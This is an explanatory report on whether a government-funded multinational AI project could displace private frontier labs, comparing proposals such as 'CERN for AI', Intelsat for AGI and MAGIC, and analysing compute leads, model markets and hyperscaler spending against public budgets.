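# Whether a joint public AI project could outcompete private frontier labs

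## What is a joint public AI project, and which companies would it compete with?

A joint public AI project is an organisation that several governments fund and oversee to build advanced artificial intelligence. No such organisation trains leading models today. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) wrote that he knew of no frontier effort under an international body or run by a national government. A joint project would compete with frontier labs, the private companies that train models at or near the most capable level reached so far. Their leaders often name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.

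Proposals for a joint project differ on what should happen to these companies. Some would have governments ban frontier training outside the project. Others would let the labs continue and rely on the joint project being bigger or better. Under the second approach, displacement means that private labs stop training frontier models because it is no longer profitable, not because a law forbids it.

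### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the network to predict missing pieces of text, images and other data. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guesses. A second round of training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks, and each run takes computing power.

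All of this happens on specialised chips in data centres. The industry calls their computing power "compute" and usually measures a training run in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts the growth of compute first among the causes of recent progress. By its figures, the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. With more compute, a lab can train a bigger model on more data. It can also run more experiments at once and generate artificial training data, so part of the benefit comes later, as better methods.

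The chips come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia in the United States designs them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) used the trends of the time to project a possible training run in 2030, ten thousand times the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. The 2030 run would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about what the largest nuclear power plants produce.

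Belfield listed the inputs as chips, talent, data and energy, and a few large companies held almost all of them. Methods are also an input, and newcomers place some hope in them. *Building CERN for AI*, an institutional blueprint from early 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had done well with comparatively few resources, and warned against assuming that the richest player must win. The warning is fair, but nearly two years later the best Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) are still some months behind the strongest American ones.

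### The labs and the companies behind them

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all from American companies. Juijn and colleagues' 2024 list of leading developers also included Meta and xAI, both American. Europe's best-known entrant at the time was Mistral, in Paris. Its top model ranked eleventh on a leaderboard of user ratings, and most of its funding came from American venture capital.

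A joint project would compete with both the frontier labs and the much larger companies that pay for their data centres. Most of these backers are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet owns Google's AI lab, but OpenAI and Anthropic developed outside the hyperscalers and needed someone else's data centres. Belfield found in 2024 that every frontier lab without its own data centres had entered a "compute partnership" with a hyperscaler, and that only four or five of the biggest technology companies, along with their partners, could still work at the frontier. The group of backers has widened somewhat since. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that would initially put $100 billion into American data centres. The Centre for Future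 Generations remarked at the time that the partners had yet to secure the money.

### One label, several projects

The idea is best known as "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva where states pool money for particle accelerators that no university or small country could afford alone. Training frontier AI models has also outgrown university budgets. Proposals differ on what exactly the states would fund.

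Proposals for a joint public AI project differ in what they would create. *CERN for AI*, which dates back to 2018 and comes from CLAIRE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, proposes publicly owned computing infrastructure and research that stops short of commercial products. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) uses the term "CERN for AI" for one facility that centralises frontier training runs. Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a single civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies, possibly across several sites. The organisers of a Geneva debate, GCSP's *CERN for AI*, had to ask whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or just a way of sharing costs.

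The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. Its tally reaches the public discussion second-hand, through a reply under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the writer of the reply composed it with the AI model Claude, so the details deserve some caution. According to that reply, the catalogue turned up four different things:

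- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs
- an international institute that tests models for safety
- a way to keep Europe competitive in compute
- a joint project that builds frontier models itself

Only the first and the last would clearly make governments compete with the labs. A testing institute would not sell a competing product, and a European computing facility might well have the labs as customers.

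### Five proposals

The Centre for Future Generations has the most detailed European plan. The founding members would be the states of the European Union and the European Economic Area, joined by trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The project would aim to build general-purpose AI that people can trust, with a budget of €30–35 billion over the first three years. It would start with research and help for European industry, and should "one day" be able to push forward the most advanced systems in the world. Companies would co-fund the project and, as partners, bring its results to market. The plan relies on pooling money, talent and compute to reach the frontier, and does not depend on restricting anyone else.

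Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies, including Nvidia, TSMC, the hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would aim to carry out frontier training more safely and legitimately than companies or a single state would. Belfield sees the F-35 fighter programme as a closer model than CERN. Allies shared the costs of the F-35 under American leadership, though the programme became notorious for overruns. The partners would agree on a pilot, order the next generation of chips in advance, train a model, and scale up if that went well. In the fourth of five phases, they would bring the remaining private projects into the partnership. Chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, or at some point only to the partnership, and older chips would pass to other users once the next generation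 arrived. Belfield says explicitly that this would not mean "banning" private training, and a company that stayed outside could still train smaller models. But the partnership would have an exclusive privilege, meaning access that a state gives the project and withholds from private labs, and for a lab without chips the effect may be close to that of a ban.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental consortium that built a worldwide satellite network and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the terms and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their role in the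 chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% between them, and other countries and investors the rest. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more existing labs and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would also have a legal mandate, meaning a law or treaty that bars frontier training outside the project. Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under its oversight.

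*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any state could join and share the benefits. The plan relies almost entirely on law. Signatories would order cloud providers to block all other training runs above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. MAGIC's researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed. Such an institution would lose an open race against the labs, as Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis accept when they write of a "safety tax" on slower, safer methods. They don't address whether states would agree to the moratorium on other large training runs.

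Bostrom prefers private firms to a new public body. Under his "open global investment" model, private firms build AGI, people and governments around the world buy shares in them, and the host government sets the safety rules. The model is meant to spread profit and influence widely while relying on property law that already works. One version has many competing firms, similar to today. In the other, a government subsidises a single firm and may hold back its rivals by restricting their chips or refusing them licences.

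In an appendix, Bostrom also writes that creating a "CERN for AGI" would not by itself remove competing companies. A massive project would absorb a significant share of the world's compute and talent, but Bostrom doubts that any version feasible at present would be big enough to gain a commanding lead. He thinks a monopoly would probably require a binding agreement among all capable states to keep everyone else out. Bostrom gives no estimate to support this judgement, but one can try to calculate how much compute and talent would shift, which is central to whether a joint project could outcompete private labs.

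### Why people want displacement, and what they fear from it

The main attraction of a joint project is that, without a close rival, it could slow down at a dangerous moment. Labs that compete closely have reason to release models quickly and cut corners on safety. Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. It attributes most of the benefit of an international project to a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in fact, and a check on the leading country's power.

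Security is another reason. A stolen model is as dangerous as the original, and according to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Governments have more experience of keeping secrets from other states. Legitimacy is also a concern, because a handful of executives now make decisions that could affect everybody. Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties and put the allied one first on five of them, though last on feasibility. The rankings are one researcher's opinion, and Belfield describes the debate as unsettled.

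Those who are wary of the idea worry most about power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if several projects became one. Fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also face less pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker tools. Centralising could help or harm security, since a single project would offer attackers fewer ways in but be a far more tempting target, and China might respond by speeding up its own work. The paper tentatively concludes that centralising Western development is probably harmful on balance. A later Forethought note by MacAskill tentatively leans the other way.

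Public AI's *Airbus for AI* lists models that states have already funded, including Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra. The labs behind such models have powerful supercomputers but little skill in product development and no access to risk capital, so hardly anybody uses their models. A joint project with the same weaknesses would not displace any private lab. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version of a joint project is one more lab trying to catch up, which would do little for safety.

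### Two reference cases

Whether displacement is plausible depends heavily on who takes part, and the proposals fall into two broad groups.

The middle-power project is a joint project without the United States or China. The Centre for Future Generations' plan is one example. Another is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" can feasibly produce frontier models. The *Blueprint* also reports that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, which leaves about a quarter for all other countries, including China. Belfield considered a similar coalition as a fallback for allies that the United States shut out. It could draw on Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield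 considered it second-best and doubted its credibility, partly because the East Asian members depend on the United States for their defence.

The US-led project is a joint project of the United States and allied countries, as in Belfield's partnership and MacAskill's Intelsat proposal. The leading labs and hyperscalers are subject to US law, so the United States could favour the project in ways that no middle power could. These companies would also be the project's most likely contractors. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates to build its models, and Belfield expects the US government to want such companies to partner willingly, partly to avoid long lawsuits.

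## What would count as outcompeting private labs?

Governments could fund a joint project, train an excellent model and still leave the private labs where they were. Whether the project had outcompeted them would depend on the standard. There are at least five, from weakest to strongest:

1. Parity once: the project trains one model as good as the best private model of the day.
2. Lasting parity: the project keeps up as private labs release new models.
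3. A lasting lead: the project's best model stays some number of months ahead of every private one.
4. Unprofitability: private labs can no longer earn back what frontier training costs them.
5. Deterrence: investors stop funding private frontier training because they expect no return from it.

A public project would start to displace private labs by making them unprofitable. But a lab that loses money can keep training for as long as somebody covers the losses, so the project would fully displace private labs only if it also deterred their funders.

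Whether a project has even matched the private labs is a matter of judgement. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, combined four tests of coding, web research and office work, and K3 scored higher than Fable 5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues still preferred Fable for their own daily work. Anthropic had built better products around it, and developers can train a model to do well on public tests. A joint project could therefore match the labs on benchmarks and still be worse in ways customers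 notice.

### Which standard each aim needs

Matching private labs once would show that a public institution can build a frontier model, and would give outside researchers one to study. But that model would soon be outdated. Vercel, an American company, runs a gateway through which software developers send requests to many labs' models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July, 81% of the gateway's traffic, measured in tokens (the fragments of text by which labs charge for use), went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier.

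To provide public access, a project would have to stay nearly level with the private labs over time. Schools, hospitals and small firms could benefit greatly from a model some months behind the best, provided the project kept training new ones. Such a model could also serve governments that want a reserve in case another country cuts off their supply, as happened for three weeks in June when US export controls cut off Fable 5. But displacing the labs could reduce public access, because, as Forethought warns, a project without rivals would have less reason to sell its best systems.

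The project can slow down safely only if it has a lasting lead. If it stops for four months to test a dangerous model, its nearest rival gains four months, so the lead has to be longer than all the pauses put together. That rival may be a Chinese lab rather than an American one. Forethought explains that the outsized training runs in MacAskill's proposal are meant to put the project "decisively ahead" so that it can slow down safely. But a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment.

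A lead only delays when others can build the same kind of model. Preventing anyone outside the project from training one requires deterrence or a legal mandate. Ending the race among private labs also requires one of these, since labs that trail the project can still race each other for second place.

### How long a compute advantage lasts

A compute lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the compute that the leader has today. Suppose the project has r times as much compute as its rival, and the rival multiplies its own compute by g every year. After t years the rival has g^t times what it started with, and it reaches the project's present level when g^t = r. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

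months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

OpenAI's recent growth is a reasonable guide to g. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The electrical capacity of its data centres tripled each year, and newer chips did more with each watt. If rivals keep growing at that pace, a threefold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of about 9.5 months, and a tenfold advantage to about 20 months.

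| Rival's yearly growth | Twofold advantage | Threefold advantage | Tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 4 | 6 months | 9.5 months | 20 months |
| g = 3 | 7.6 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| g = 2 | 12 months | 19 months | 40 months |

Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, each extra month of lead takes more compute than the last. Going from a threefold to a tenfold advantage takes more than three times the compute but only about doubles the lead.

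At g = 2 every lead lasts twice as long as at g = 4, and growth could plausibly slow. The world's total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects that within a few years OpenAI and Anthropic will no longer be able to outgrow the rest of the industry. After that, fourfold annual growth would require the industry's capital expenditure to more than double each year, from a base that may already be $1 trillion. A slowdown would make any advantage last longer, but it would also make a large one harder to build, because the project would be buying from the same chip factories as the labs. OpenAI alone used an estimated 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so ten times as much would have been all of it or more. A project could get a larger compute advantage in a single training run by using little compute for inference, but it would then have few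 users.

The lead also shrinks if the project's compute grows more slowly than its rivals'. If a project starts with three times a lab's compute and doubles it each year while the lab quadruples its own, the lab catches up after 19 months and leads from then on. This matters for an organisation whose budget is fixed several years ahead.

### What the formula leaves out

More compute does not translate directly into a better model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using it better. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

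Whoever has more compute probably has an advantage in inventing better methods. Researchers have to test ideas at scale, and labs use most of their research compute on experiments rather than on the final training run. Some methods also save more compute as models get larger. A joint project with enough chips would eventually share this advantage, but it would first have to run many of the experiments the labs have already done.

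Copying helps the follower more. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of o1's compute speculative. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that an updated R1 caught up with o1 after 8.5 months, where the formula would give 20 months for a tenfold advantage. However, even a lab that knows exactly what to do needs perhaps three months for a new training run.

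Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, may save the most compute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. A leader can make this much harder by not releasing its best model.

The effects add up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. At g = 4, that should have put Zhipu at least 20 months behind OpenAI. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months on the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues used. A six-month gap corresponds to a twofold compute advantage, so Zhipu seems to have made up a factor of about five by other means. This is a rough comparison of spending with test scores, but it suggests that a tenfold compute advantage could give a joint project a lead of well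 under a year. The project's private rivals would have more money and researchers than Zhipu had, and they would have more to copy if the project published its research.

A lab with more compute can run more copies of its best model to speed up its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this benefit as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, a constant compute advantage could produce a growing lead in capability.

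### How far behind a model can be and still sell

Open-weight models are the best current evidence on what happens to firms behind the frontier. Between January and May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models (those available only through their developer's service) by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured 4–7 months for GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. The private figure is more credible because developers cannot see the questions in advance.

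Models this far behind sell in very large quantities. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that in the week to November 22, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, and according to MIT Sloan it accounts for only about 1% of global spending on inference.

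Open-weight labs get a much smaller share of spending than of usage. On Vercel's gateway in July, the four main open-weight labs handled 36% of tokens but received 8.6% of spending, while Anthropic handled 30% of tokens and received 65% of spending. A September survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers in Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) found a similar gap. Over a year, open models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens that US companies used but fell from 6% to 4% of their spending on models, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. A million tokens cost about $0.13 on an open model and $0.70 on a closed one. Menlo invests in Anthropic, but Vercel's figures come from actual traffic and show much the same pattern.

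Customers keep buying weaker models because much of their work doesn't need the best. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up of 25 people, was spending more on AI than on salaries when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in June. Its inference costs fell by about 95%, and requests succeeded as often as before. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI bill by almost half. Both cases come from 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Low prices matter less for demanding work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that even drastic cost differences did not fully shift demand.

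Labs behind the leaders can also earn growing revenue. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports that Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan. The gross margin on its sales to developers rose from slightly below zero to 24.6% as its cost per token fell by about 80%. Zhipu raised its prices for developers three times, and usage kept growing. MiniMax doubled its prices and took in $116.6 million over the same six months. Gross margin accounts for the cost of serving customers but not the cost of research, so these figures don't show that either company makes a profit overall. But Epoch AI names research costs as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable in April, and a follower can reduce those costs by copying.

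Having the best model does not always win customers. During 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI and Google competed for the top benchmark scores in reasoning, Anthropic worked on making Claude the default tool for programmers. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding product, Claude Code, in May 2025. A joint project with the strongest model but an awkward product could lose customers to a lab with a better product.

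If the project withheld its models, it would leave the whole market to the labs. The suspension of Fable 5 gives a small indication of how customers respond when a leading model disappears. When Fable 5 came back in July, its usage returned to its old level on Vercel's gateway, where switching models takes one line of code, but nine in ten of the teams using the model were new.

### When falling behind would end private frontier training

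Zhipu and MiniMax can live on modest revenue because they spend little on compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have much larger costs and depend on the premium that customers pay for the best models. 岳 cites Menlo's estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now take 69% of what businesses worldwide spend on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Google's share of spending on access to models through developers' software fell from 21% to 9% in that year, even though it remained one of the three leading labs. A joint project that sold a clearly better model could take a large part of this revenue.

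A lab in that position might survive by switching to smaller, cheaper models, but this would still count as displacement. The sales of open-weight makers show that a market exists for models behind the frontier, but not that this market could pay for training at the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Investors would be harder to discourage than these revenues suggest. They funded the leading labs through years of losses, and Meta is spending heavily to catch up. The lead has changed often enough that investors in a trailing lab can bet on its next model. The data centres also keep much of their value if the bet fails. Google and Meta use a large part of their AI compute for other things, such as choosing what appears in people's feeds, and xAI agreed this year to rent one data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. To deter investors, a joint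 project would have to convince them that its lead would outlast their investment and that nobody else would want the chips.

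## Could governments match what private companies spend?

Governments could afford to match any one frontier lab, and probably all of them together, though nobody has yet offered a joint project that much money. Matching Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would be far harder. Together they expect about $730 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. That equals about 2.4% of US output. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% at its peak and the Apollo programme 0.8%.

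### What the companies are spending

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capex in the four companies' reports for the third quarter of 2026. It came to just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
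| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, and its plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

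Amazon and Alphabet both told investors to expect considerably more spending in 2027, without giving a number. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars from the four companies is likely. Higher forecasts mostly cover more companies. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from five American hyperscalers, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). S&P Global Ratings expects more than $1.3 trillion from six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, according to Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from nine companies, four of them Chinese.

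The growth in spending may not last much longer. A chart of analysts' forecasts from the fund manager Vanguard shows hyperscaler capex rising from $416 billion in 2025 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. A joint project that began spending in 2029 might face rivals whose spending was very large but no longer growing fast. But forecasts several years out deserve little trust, given that Alphabet alone had raised its spending plan for 2026 three times by July.

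### What a single lab spends and raises

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent much less than OpenAI in 2025 but is catching up. Its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. In its filings before going public, Anthropic said its leases and other deals oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) gives a lower figure from the prospectus, at least $389.9 billion in compute spending. The two totals probably cover different sets of contracts.

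Labs can also raise large sums at once. Anthropic's initial public offering in November brought in about $81 billion, the largest on record. Existing shareholders sold some of the shares, so the company itself received $79.4 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). That would pay for nearly 14 months of commitments at the coming year's rate, before counting any revenue.

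Nobody publishes the frontier labs' combined spending on compute, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough calculation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used a third to a half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, or three to four times as much as OpenAI alone. If spending is proportional to use, the five labs' compute costs $150–200 billion in 2026. The upper end seems more likely, because Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI.

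### Why a rental bill and capex are hard to compare

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. A year's rent pays for a year's use of chips and buildings, along with electricity, maintenance, interest and the owner's profit. Capital spending buys assets that will work for years. About 65% of what Alphabet spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, parts of which can last 40 years.

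If a cloud company wants to earn back the price of its equipment in three years, it has to charge about a third of that price each year, plus running costs. On this assumption, an annual rental bill of $50 billion could imply equipment worth up to $150 billion. A joint project that wanted to own as much equipment as OpenAI rents would need most of that $150 billion at the start, though its costs in later years would be much lower.

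Renting chips would spread the cost but expose the project to market prices. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% this year. According to the investor-data company Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose faster than its revenue in the third quarter, and Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A new public project that had to move quickly would also be renting at short notice.

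Adding the labs' bills to hyperscaler capex would count many chips twice, because the rent that labs pay repays the capex. Much of the capex is also unrelated to frontier labs. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, and it serves all kinds of customers.

How much a joint public project would need to spend depends on its goal. To train and run a model as good as OpenAI's, it would need to spend roughly as much on compute as OpenAI does. But a private lab that started losing to the project could rent more of the compute now used for other work, and hyperscalers that owned part of the lab would have good reason to help. To persuade investors that no private lab could catch up, the project would have to compete with a large part of hyperscalers' total capital spending.

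### What governments have paid for and planned

Juijn and colleagues break down the European plan's €30–35 billion budget, using a central estimate of €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
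| Electricity | €1.5 billion |
| Maintenance and other operations | €1 billion |

About €24.5 billion of this budget is capital spending. The whole budget, roughly $36 billion, would cover about 16 days of the four hyperscalers' capital spending at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic raised more than twice that amount in its share sale.

Even so, the plan would be huge by the standards of international science, at about €10.5 billion a year. CERN's member states contribute roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. The European Union pays a little under half the cost of building ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and set aside €5.6 billion for 2021 to 2027, or €0.8 billion a year. Juijn and colleagues instead compare the AI project with the EU Chips Act, a programme of similar size to support semiconductor manufacturing.

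National crash programmes have been much larger. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US output and Apollo took 0.8%. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) applies those shares to the American economy of 2025 and arrives at about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. These figures exceed the two programmes' inflation-adjusted costs because the country is now much richer. The United States did not sustain either peak for long.

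In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that an Apollo-sized budget of around $230 billion a year could buy nearly all the AI hardware they expected the United States to acquire over the next few years. Amazon's capex for 2026 is now nearly that large, though it covers much more than AI hardware. Berg and Ho also assumed that the government would consolidate private companies' compute into its project. Taking those companies' chips would remove them as competitors, but it would require powers that ordinary buyers don't have.

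### What share of output each project would need

The founders and early partners in the European plan, which can represent a middle-power project, are the EU and European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Together they produce roughly $29 trillion a year at 2025 exchange rates. For a US-led project, the nine founders in MacAskill's Intelsat proposal produce about $51 trillion, including $30.5 trillion from the United States. Output in 2026 is a few per cent higher, so the shares of output below are slightly too large.

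| Yearly sum to match | Middle-power project | US-led project | United States alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute bill in 2026 ($50 billion) | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| All five frontier labs' compute in 2026 (about $200 billion) | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Four hyperscalers' capex in 2026 ($730 billion) | 2.5% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Forecast hyperscaler capex in 2027 ($1.1 trillion) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

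The middle powers would need to spend almost the same shares of output as the United States would alone, because their combined economy is nearly as large. Matching OpenAI's spending would take less than half the share of output that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, and matching all five labs would take slightly less than the share it spent on Apollo. The European plan, at about 0.04% of the middle powers' output, is far below either. Matching the four hyperscalers would take three times the share spent on Apollo. For comparison, NATO members have pledged to spend 3.5% of output on core defence by 2035, and many expect to struggle to meet that target.

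A US-led project could match private spending more easily if the other members actually paid. If the United States paid 52% of a $200 billion budget, the same as its share of the equity in MacAskill's proposal, it would contribute about 0.34% of its GDP, a smaller share than the Manhattan Project took. Since part of the remaining equity would go to outside investors, the project could also raise some of its money in the same markets as Anthropic.

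These sums would only match what private companies spend, and only for a year. Spending three times as much as OpenAI on compute would cost $150 billion, or about 0.5% of the middle powers' output, and spending ten times as much would cost $500 billion, or 1.7%. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled again in 2027, even matching it would take $150 billion. A newcomer would also start without the equipment its rivals already have. Fitzgerald puts the four hyperscalers' total capital spending to date at over $2 trillion, though the older chips have lost much of their value.

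### What states can do that companies cannot

Rich countries can usually borrow at lower interest rates than companies, because they can raise taxes to repay their debts. Borrowing has also become more expensive for AI companies, which Ortutay attributes partly to fears of inflation and partly to the sector's enormous need for cash.

Cheaper borrowing would save a government a modest amount on chips. If it bought $150 billion of equipment and paid two percentage points less interest than a company, it would save $3 billion a year, while the equipment would lose $25 billion of value a year over a six-year life. Cheaper borrowing matters more for buildings and power stations, which last for decades.

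A joint project's bigger advantage may be patience, because it could lose money for years without having to protect a share price. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported its third-quarter results, wiping out $500 billion of market value in the worst trading day in its history. Investors disliked the slowdown in its search business as well as its spending. But investors have been patient too. Three weeks later Anthropic, still unprofitable under standard accounting rules, sold its shares at a higher price than originally planned.

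### If private investment collapsed

Governments might not need to match today's spending if private investors lost confidence. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in during the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its spending on property and equipment, fell from $14.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 to negative $42.4 billion in the following 12 months (Amazon, 2026). Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion in nine months, and its quarterly interest bill more than tripled from a year earlier to $1.7 billion, according to 董 in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*.

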